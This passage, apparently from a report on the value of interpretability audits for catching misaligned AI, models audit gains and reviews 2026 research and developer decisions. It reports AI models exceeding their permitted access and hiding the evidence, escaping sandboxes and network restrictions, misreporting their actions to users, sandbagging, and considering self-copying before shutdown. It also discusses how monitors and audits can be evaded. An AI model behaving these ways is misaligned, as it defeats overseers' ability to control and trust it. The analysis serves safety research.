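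The formula for the audit's gain can still show what false-alarm rate would be tolerable. The table uses four of the success rates as if they were detection rates, with the example's illustrative prior and stakes (p = 0.1, B = 1, L = 5).

| AuditBench result used as d | d | Highest f at which flags change the decision | Gain if f were 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, hardest models | 0.222 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
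| Chat alone, all models | 0.355 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Best tool, all models | 0.580 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Best tool, easiest models | 0.866 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The best tool's overall score is close to the example's d of 0.6, but the tool's value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.29, depending on its false-alarm rate, which nobody measured.

Problems with two current tools suggest that audits will produce false alarms. One interpretability tool in AuditBench alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Success with this tool fell to 22.3%. Natural language autoencoders also produce invented claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced this problem with a short extra phase of training that rewarded true claims and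 penalised false ones, but it measured accuracy only on claims that someone could check against the text. Invented claims about a model's motives are harder to check, and they are the kind most likely to trigger a flag.

One of their tests has the same gap as AuditBench. They gave a model clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so, and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions revealed the fabrication. Because they discarded the honest cases, the test can't measure how often the autoencoder would report a fabrication that never happened.

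### From planted behaviour to natural behaviour

Researchers can score an audit of a test model because they know which behaviour was planted in it. But a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally, and several studies from 2026 suggest that the difference is large.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small test models to each show one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They varied the training method but adjusted it so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. One of the four interpretability tools they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. Its success rate fell to 16.3% on a further set of models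 that had learned the behaviour only by imitating the first set's outputs. It averaged 10.8% on models that had learned the behaviour during one late stage of their ordinary training, instead of in extra training afterwards. Learning a behaviour during ordinary training is probably closer to how natural misalignment would arise.

If d in the example fell by the same proportion as the oracle's detection rate did between the first and second sets, it would drop from 0.6 to about 0.24. With f still at 0.1, the gain from the audit would fall from 0.21 to about 0.03. This is only a rough guide, because the test models had about a billion parameters each and their behaviours were harmless. Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results by comparing each test model with a version that lacked the behaviour, and a developer worried about a frontier model often has no such version.

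Tests can also understate how well an audit would work on a frontier model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that training had damaged many published test models, making them worse at ordinary conversation or causing them to reason in unnatural ways. They examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into likely next words. The tool revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A healthy frontier model might therefore be easier to read with this tool than a damaged test model, so a funder can't correct for test conditions by cutting every detection rate by the same fraction.

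Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts, rather than planting it. They then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, a model misread the range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked a second AI model to predict, from the original conversation and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

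None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it still held after a more capable model spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools. Karvonen and colleagues explain that planted behaviour tends to show up as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, that word is active inside the network even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. A natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, where the auditor can already see it. The tools described the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. The natural language autoencoder stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

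This is the most direct evidence on natural behaviour, but predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from detecting a hidden aim. A model with a lasting aim might carry it into unrelated conversations, where it would be out of place in the same way as a secret word. A model that misbehaves only when its situation gives it a reason to is more like the cases that Karvonen and colleagues studied. Estimates of q therefore depend largely on which kind of misalignment frontier models would have. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) calls the interpretability tools applied to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a step change, but leaves open whether monitoring for emotion-like internal states would catch the most dangerous behaviour or systematically miss it.

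Anthropic has used such tools on frontier models that misbehaved. Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing works at Anthropic) describe an early version of Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain more access to a computer system than it should have had, then removed the evidence. The natural language autoencoder's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers also used the tool to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned.

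These successes involve natural behaviour in frontier models, but they are anecdotes. Nobody knows how many similar cases the tool missed or how often it suggested a sinister motive that was not there. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers use interpretability mainly on questions that no other method can settle, and so present most of the findings with caveats. They also examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain odd behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool's human-complementary value may therefore be small even where its findings are correct.

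### Whether an audit keeps working

The earlier calculation for ten similar releases multiplied 0.063 by ten, which is correct only if the audit works equally well on all of them. If the audit instead had an illustrative 0.2 chance of permanently failing at each new release, the expected gain would be 0.28 rather than 0.63.

Some tools still work after small changes to the model they were built for. A natural language autoencoder is trained to read one model, and training a new one for every modified copy would take more resources than the audit itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on 12 copies of their original models that had since been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The autoencoders stated the word at between 14% and 27% of the positions they read, which may be enough to reveal the secret,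 since an auditor can read many positions in a text. They gave different answers when copies with different secrets read the same text, so they weren't just paraphrasing the text. But these copies had only been lightly adjusted, whereas a new generation of models can differ in architecture, training data and abilities.

Larger changes are harder. Szablewski and colleagues found that switching to a different base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable behaviour. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. Its method compares a reading of a model's internal activity with thresholds set on known-clean and known-misaligned examples, so it can measure both d and f. Readings transferred from one model family to another scored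 77–90% at separating clean from misaligned models on five pairs of families. But every test of whether the transferred reading could correct the behaviour failed at least one control. Detection may therefore transfer between model families when repair does not, at least for misalignment that comes from training on insecure code.

A clean audit result can also go out of date because the model has become more capable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in which models had an unforced opportunity to weaken a control over themselves. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several comparison models got the best possible score, but they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered copying themselves. A more capable successor with the same inclinations might notice the interruption.

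A tool's advantage over simpler methods can also shrink. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to identify an essay writer's native language and the period in which a book was written. Qwen did better with an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's internal activity than with the text, which suggests that the model had picked up information it could not report directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a tool had less to add. A developer that can use a model that strong as its auditor should compare the auditor's results with and without any new tool.

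### Goals and doubts at the laboratories

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued optimistically that people can still steer the order in which AI technologies arrive, even though nobody can stop the underlying progress. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. Understanding how models work is a more demanding aim, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites his projection that this could take 5 to 10 years.

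Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he no longer believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He thinks that neither interpretability nor testing a model's behaviour offers high reliability, and that interpretability should be one part of a portfolio. In December 2025, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with clear answers that stand in for a real safety problem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model knew it was being tested, in which a simple way of altering internal activity had worked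 better than complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

The 2026 evidence, including AuditBench and Karvonen and colleagues' study, both of which involved people at Anthropic, supports Nanda's caution about reliability. By late 2026 Anthropic was regularly using natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits, so its tools had become useful enough to produce leads, but none of the published tests shows that they reliably detect most problems. AuditBench also fits Google DeepMind's advice to begin with simple methods, since its three best tools needed no access to the target's internals. But according to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify the models in an auditing game that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on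 tests.

How much the disagreement between Amodei and Nanda matters to a funder depends on the funder's prior. The audit in the running example misses 40% of misaligned models, so Nanda could doubt that anyone will build a highly reliable audit and still give this one a q of 0.3 or more. Suppose a highly reliable audit catches 95% of misaligned models and flags 5% of sound ones (again, illustrative numbers). At a prior of 0.1, the reliable audit would be worth 0.43 and the weaker one 0.21. At a prior of 0.3, they would be worth 0.59 and 0.03. A funder who expects developers to release by default can therefore support interpretability without believing that Amodei's goal is achievable. A funder who thinks models are dangerous enough to hold back by default needs a highly reliable audit, and should take Nanda's doubts much more seriously.

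Some researchers doubt that anyone can forecast the payoff of the best work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* imagines asking Newton or Darwin, before they had developed their theories, to predict how those theories would change the world. This is a fair objection to using q to judge exploratory research, but a weaker one when researchers are seeking money to build a particular audit.

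### Putting a number on q

The funder can start from a reference class, a set of comparable past attempts with known outcomes. The three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had all been useful in earlier auditing work, but none helped on natural behaviour. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, adds one success and one failure to this record, which gives the next such tool a 1 in 5 chance of success. That is a starting estimate for the step from planted to natural behaviour, where the illustrative figure above was 0.5. The funder might raise it because the tools were tested on a task other than detecting misalignment, or lower it because all three read the same kind of internal activity and so count as fewer than three separate attempts.

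The choice of reference class can determine the estimate of q. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* that most interpretability research has not led to changes in models, deployment or policy. A funder who counted all interpretability papers would get a very low q, but most of that research was not intended to produce an audit. A better class would be projects whose researchers promised a test for a specific decision, including tests in fields such as medicine. The funder should choose the class before counting the successes, because it is easy to find one that supports a favourite project.

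Structured expert judgement can adjust the starting point. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the IDEA protocol to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts first give their own estimates, then see and discuss each other's, then revise them privately, and an analyst combines the results. Murray and colleagues break each risk into steps and ask for a most likely value and a range at each step. They then draw many random values from those ranges to estimate the range for the whole risk. Their estimates concern the probability and size of harm, but a funder could use the same procedure to estimate the chance that research succeeds. The panel should include people who don't work on the method being assessed, because the people who work on it know it best but also have the most to gain from a high estimate.

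The experts need a definition of success that is more specific than "the audit works", so that someone could check it. For example, a milestone might be that, by a stated date, auditors who don't know which models are misaligned flag at least 60% of the misaligned models and at most 10% of the sound ones. The experts can then estimate how likely the audit is to do as well on natural misbehaviour, given that it reached the first milestone. If they ignore that condition, their estimate may be too low, because a method that has passed one test is more likely to pass the next. Dividing a project into many steps can also make success look less likely than it is, unless the experts raise each conditional probability to account for the extra steps. The funder can check for this by asking a separate group to estimate q, the overall probability of success, directly and discussing any large difference.

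A milestone should measure the audit's performance on the task that matters. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their autoencoders through 500 rounds of training. Results on every test of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the autoencoders' training score, which measures how well the internal activity can be reconstructed from a description, kept improving, but they got worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a piece of mental arithmetic. A funder who used the training score as the milestone would have missed this decline.

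In the illustrative breakdown of q, the step to natural behaviour is the most likely to end the project, with a 0.5 chance of failure, so under staged funding it should come early. It need not be expensive, because Karvonen and colleagues' system can investigate a natural behaviour for one or two dollars. A team could test an early prototype on natural behaviours before spending years improving its score on planted ones.

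A single q also treats research as if it either succeeds or fails. Experts could instead give probabilities for audits of different quality, as in this illustrative set:

| Result of the research | Probability | Gain at a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong audit (d = 0.9, f = 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| The example's audit (d = 0.6, f = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Weak audit (d = 0.3, f = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.06 |
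| No audit | 0.5 | 0 |

The chance of an audit at least as good as the example's is still 0.3, but the expected gain is 0.095 instead of 0.063, because the audit could be better than the example's and because even a weaker one has a little value.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful missing experiment, and one of the simplest, is to include sound models in an auditing game without telling the auditors which ones are sound. In the example, with a detection rate of 0.6, flags stop changing the decision once the false-alarm rate f exceeds a third. If auditors raised no false alarms on eight sound models, f would be unlikely to be that high, because a rate above a third would produce that result less than 4% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that f is below 0.1 would take 29 sound models without a false alarm. The models must really differ, because repeated audits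 of one model mostly give the same result. They also need to be checked for problems first, because an apparent false alarm could be a real discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their base model may have had quirks of its own.

To measure the detection rate, Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models that learned the same behaviour in several different ways and show it equally often. Wang and colleagues would also check that the models still converse and reason normally. An audit that caught 60% of the behaviours learned in each way would deserve more confidence than one that averaged 60% by catching nearly all of those learned one way and few of those learned another.

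Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives such as prompting, and to test them on large models and realistic data. They also ask whether a finding holds on new models without being rediscovered each time. For an audit, this would mean applying the method and its thresholds unchanged to the next generation of models.

Developers could provide the evidence that outsiders can't. When a frontier model misbehaves during training, as the early version of Mythos Preview did, its developer could keep that version and a later one in which the problem no longer appears. Auditors who had not heard about the incident could then examine both. A few dozen such pairs from several companies would give the first estimates of d and f for misalignment that nobody planted, but only for problems the developers had already found by other means.

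## Whether developers would act on the audit

The expected gain of 0.063 from the audit research assumes that the developer always acts on the audit's result, and the action probability a relaxes that assumption. If a developer that ignores a flag falls back on its default action and releases the model, the expected gain is

a × q × [dpL − f(1 − p)B] = a × 0.3 × 0.21.

With the example's illustrative numbers, this is 0.063 when a is 1 and 0.0315 when a is 0.5. When a is 0, even an accurate audit is worth nothing.

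The staged research programme described earlier costs 0.044 on average, so it is worth starting only if a is above about 0.7. A funder who thinks a is lower could therefore turn it down without disputing the researchers' claims about the audit. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 would add as much value as raising q from 0.3 to 0.54, so persuading developers to act may be as good a use of money as the research.

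An average action probability doesn't show which flags the developer ignores. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all releases carry a potential loss L of 3 and half carry 7. Acting on every flag is still worth 0.21 on average. If the developer acts only on flags in the low-stakes half, a is 0.5 but the research is worth 0.0135, less than half of what the formula gives. Developers could plausibly ignore the high-stakes flags, because the most dangerous models may also be the most profitable.

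A developer is sometimes right not to act on a flag. If it investigates flagged models and correctly clears half of the sound ones, it acts on only 70% of flags, but the audit's gain rises from 0.21 to 0.255. A low rate of action is a problem when the developer overrides flags without new evidence. It has a motive to do so if others bear most of the harm, or if it expects a rival to deploy first, as in Tan's race model.

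### Decisions that a flag could change

An audit could help developers decide not only whether to release a model publicly, but also whether to continue a training run, whether to let employees use the model, how much it may do without human approval, and whether to rely on it for safety research.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for deployment, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For training runs, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that several senior managers review the safety argument and that each have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic escalates serious cases to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind escalates them to its safety councils.

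The table follows OpenAI's arrangements where the company has published them. The entries for autonomy and safety research are inferences, as are some of the responses to a flag.

| Decision | Default action | Who decides | What a flag would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a training run | Continue | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | Pause, find the cause and return to an earlier version |
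| Internal use | Give employees access after a safety review | Safety reviewers, sometimes with the Safety Advisory Group | Keep the model in an isolated environment |
| Public release | Release on the planned date | Senior leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Hold the model back or retrain it |
| Autonomy given to the model | Widen its permissions as it becomes more capable | Product and safety teams, then the customer | Require human approval for risky actions |
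| Reliance on it for safety research | Use the most capable model available | Research leads | Recheck its work with people or another model |

An audit just before release would come too late to prevent some failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A flawed model used internally can also do lasting damage by producing training data or grading other models. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore ask training teams to track these uses so they can undo the effects.

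Rules can change the default action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Suppose a similar rule barred release until a model passed the audit in the running example. The developer would get 0 without an audit and 0.61 with one, but 0.40 of that gain would only restore the value of releases that the rule had blocked. A funder should count the full 0.61 only if the rule would exist whether or not anyone built the audit.

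### Retraining after a flag

A developer is more likely to act on a flag if it loses little by doing so. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 proposal for early human-level AI systems, describes a response that would set the developer back less than shelving the model. The developer would use many methods to audit the model several times during training. If an audit found signs of misalignment, researchers would quickly look for the likely cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, change something and try again. They would repeat this until the signs disappeared, or change plans if the failures persisted. Problems found by monitoring after release could restart the process. Anthropic gives an early example in which partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

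Suppose, for illustration, that in the running example each retraining lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1, each new version has the same 0.1 prior probability of misalignment, and the audit keeps working. Retraining after every flag then gives the developer an expected value of 0.70, which is 0.30 more than releasing without an audit. Shelving flagged models instead gives a gain of 0.21 over releasing without an audit.

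The option to retrain also changes the incentives of the developer described earlier, which bears a loss of only 1 and gains 0.2 by releasing a flagged model. Retraining is worth about 0.79 to this developer, so it would retrain rather than release the model as long as retraining cost less than 0.6. The audit, which was worthless without this option, would then improve the outcome for everyone.

These figures assume that each new version's chance of being misaligned is independent of the last version's. If the cause of the misalignment survives retraining, each new version has the same flaw, and the audit may miss it. With up to three attempts, the share of misaligned models that the developer ends up holding back falls from 60% to about 22%, and the gain falls to about 0.09. Anthropic accepts that repeated testing can select for models that evade the tests. It estimates that a large and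 varied set of good tests might withstand thousands of rounds, while two or three tests might fail after a few, so the proposal calls for finding the cause of a flag before retraining.

Anthropic also expects many warning signs to be ambiguous. It says that how far a developer investigates them should depend partly on whether other developers are taking greater risks, so even a developer following this plan might investigate less when it is behind.

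### How developers behaved in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised stricter safeguards as models crossed set capability thresholds. The old policy also included a commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy has public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, regular risk reports, and a separate list of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

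People disagree about how firm the pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in it, points out that the policy had always allowed revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter replies that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

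The change is evidence about how long a commitment lasts, because Anthropic was not overriding a failed test. Anthropic (2026) says that when tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards, at reasonable cost. It doubted that it could, on its own, meet the requirements for much more capable models. Anthropic may therefore be likely to act when the cost is reasonable, and less likely as the cost rises. The company also found its thresholds more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. An audit for hidden aims could easily leave a developer with the same uncertainty about risk.

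There is more direct evidence that schedules can outweigh warnings. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, report that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees say that executives wanted the tests to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous, though the journalists saw messages from the exchange. Financial commitments may add to the pressure. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

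OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, however, is evidence that developers would act on an audit. The company had planned to release the model in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This case closely resembles the running example because the default was to release and a bad test result changed the decision.

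But OpenAI gave up relatively little by acting on this flag. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the previous model was less than a month old and that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it deploying new models without external safety checks. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a test result when doing so suits its commercial interests, but weaker evidence of what it would do when the two conflict.

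Pauses in training are more informative because they set the company back more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes accept a real setback to its work, but both followed incidents. Acting on a flag would mean accepting a similar setback before anything had gone wrong.

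The September incident also shows how slowly a company can act on a warning. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds, but only once someone gives the order.

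OpenAI has also proposed stricter rules for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and the guidelines do not cover internal use or public release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

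In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, though they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. If they are right, a flag may be less likely to reach the people who decide.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay suggests that a developer can accept some delay without a crisis, though not that it would do so because of an audit.

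### The missing case for interpretability

According to the public record, interpretability evidence was not the deciding factor in any of these cases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests and paused training in September after an agent reached the internet. Anthropic changed its policy in response to ambiguous capability tests, competition and politics.

The nearest example is OpenAI's monitoring system. Help Net Security reports that classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and send suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. An internal signal can therefore start the process that leads to a pause, but the pause also depends on what the model did.

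Interpretability may soon have a more direct role. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its systems. One of them, Goodfire, is an interpretability company that will study models during training. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and describes the work as debugging and alignment. Such findings could improve a model without stopping a release.

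A flag based only on a model's internals would probably be harder to act on than the Astra results. Executives can read a transcript in which a model lies about its work, and customers would dislike such a model. In the running example, the audited model behaves well in tests and looks ready to sell, so the only reason to hold it back would be a technical finding that executives may not know how to judge. A funder shouldn't assume that an action probability estimated from behavioural tests applies here.

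### Discretion, published commitments and legal duties

Discretion lets a developer consider everything it knows, including evidence that a flag is a false alarm, but it also leaves the decision with people who have a release date to meet. OpenAI proposes giving several managers a veto, which could help. If each of three managers had an independent 50% chance of acting on a flag (an illustrative figure), there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would act. Their decisions would not be independent, though, because they work under the same deadlines and for the same leaders. OpenAI's guidelines also propose judging the managers of a training run partly on its safety case, which would give them a personal reason to act.

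Published commitments make it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome audit result. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting risk thresholds and safeguards in advance and being prepared to pause if the safeguards are not in place. But a developer can revise its own commitment, as Anthropic did. Many thresholds also measure what a model can do, whereas an audit would test what it is inclined to do. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the firm thresholds cover biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards are in a separate group for further research, so evidence of a hidden aim would not by itself cross any firm threshold.

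A commitment shared across the industry would reduce the competitive disadvantage of acting on the audit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for common thresholds, with each developer demonstrating adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which could give interpretability research a defined use. But InfoCom notes that the proposal does not settle how the thresholds would be enforced, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures on how well a model predicts text, its main proposed measure of progress.

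Legal duties are harder for a developer to drop, but the present ones mainly require procedures and disclosure. Anthropic's February announcement mentions laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, which require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. Having such a framework does not in itself oblige a developer to hold back a flagged model.

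A law could penalize developers for releasing a flagged model. For the developer that bears a loss of only 1, a penalty above 0.2 would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. If regulators caught only one such release in four, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8. But the developer would then prefer to skip the audit, because releasing without one is worth 0.80 to it, while running the audit and shelving flagged models is worth 0.77. The law would therefore also have to require the audit.

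A rule that developers must act on the audit also needs a limit on false alarms. If the audit flagged half of all sound models, holding back every flagged model would lower the expected value by 0.15. Regulators should therefore require action only on audits whose error rates have been measured, and let developers appeal when an independent investigation clears the model.

Governments can also intervene without a clear standard. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes how the US administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 and appeared to limit access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The article argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. Such a government can hold a model back, but a clean audit has no value if it can't change the government's decision.

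### Keeping governments able to respond

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments build the capacity to act before they know what action they will need. Writing for LawAI, a legal research organisation, they define transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Their argument has four assumptions:

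- There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years.
- Its capabilities, benefits and risks, and the best ways to manage them, are deeply uncertain.
- A technology with such large effects on national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building competent institutions will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

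Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while rapidly building institutions, information channels and legal authority. They believe many such policies would improve safety without significantly harming innovation. The legal authority would be a real option, since the government could use it if an audit revealed a serious problem and leave it unused otherwise.

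The fourth assumption is the most important for audit research. Suppose new legal authority would raise the action probability, a, from 0.5 to 0.9 but takes three years to establish, and a developer releases two models a year. If the government started establishing the authority only once the audit existed, six releases would go ahead at the lower probability. Having the authority ready would be worth 6 × 0.4 × 0.21, or about 0.50, if the research succeeded, and about 0.15 after allowing for the chance of failure. Starting early would be justified if the extra cost were less than 0.15.

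This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of government authority. A government might use it for political ends, or block useful models because officials don't understand the evidence. A government that keeps its options open would also still need a standard for judging audits to decide when to use them, and Hyperdimensional found that standard missing in June. Winter and Bullock therefore make a stronger case for building expertise and gathering information than for giving officials broad powers to stop a release.

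### Thresholds published before the results

Comparing developers' decisions with rules they published before seeing the audit results could settle much of the disagreement about the action probability, a. A useful rule would state which audit the developer will run, the audit's error rates on test models, the score that would stop a release, who can override that decision, and what new evidence they would need. If a developer then held back all five times a model failed the threshold, an action probability of only 0.5 would be hard to defend, because it would produce that record about 3% of the time.

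The record would have to include flags that the developer overrode. Companies have more reason to announce that they shelved a model than that they released one despite a warning, so public cases probably overstate *a*. Outside assessors could correct this if they saw both the results and the decisions. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's new arrangements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. But under the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Similar terms for reports on overridden flags would provide much of the missing evidence.

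Developers could also test whether they would act on an audit. Anthropic's bumpers proposal includes an exercise in which researchers deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past every test. A developer could extend this exercise by submitting such a model for release approval without telling the executives that it was a drill. If the audit flagged the model and the executives approved it anyway, the developer would learn that the weak point was the release decision. The drill would be most informative if the model had passed every behavioural test and a competitor was about to release its own model.

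## Whether the safeguard would arrive in time

An audit finished a month after a release can't affect the decision to release. The expected gain of 0.063 from the audit research holds only if a working audit is ready when the developer has to decide. A funder who doubts that it will be ready should multiply the gain from each decision by the chance that the audit is ready in time for it.

### Three releases and one research project

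Suppose the developer will make release decisions one, two and three years from now, and a working audit would add 0.21 to each. The research again has a success probability q of 0.3. If it succeeds, it takes three years on average, and the finishing time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finishing in the next month stays the same however long the team has already worked. A successful team then has a chance of 1 − e^(−t/3) of finishing by year t. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

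| Release decision | Chance that a successful team has finished | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 28% | 0.0179 |
| Year 2 | 49% | 0.0307 |
| Year 3 | 63% | 0.0398 |
| All three | | 0.0884 |

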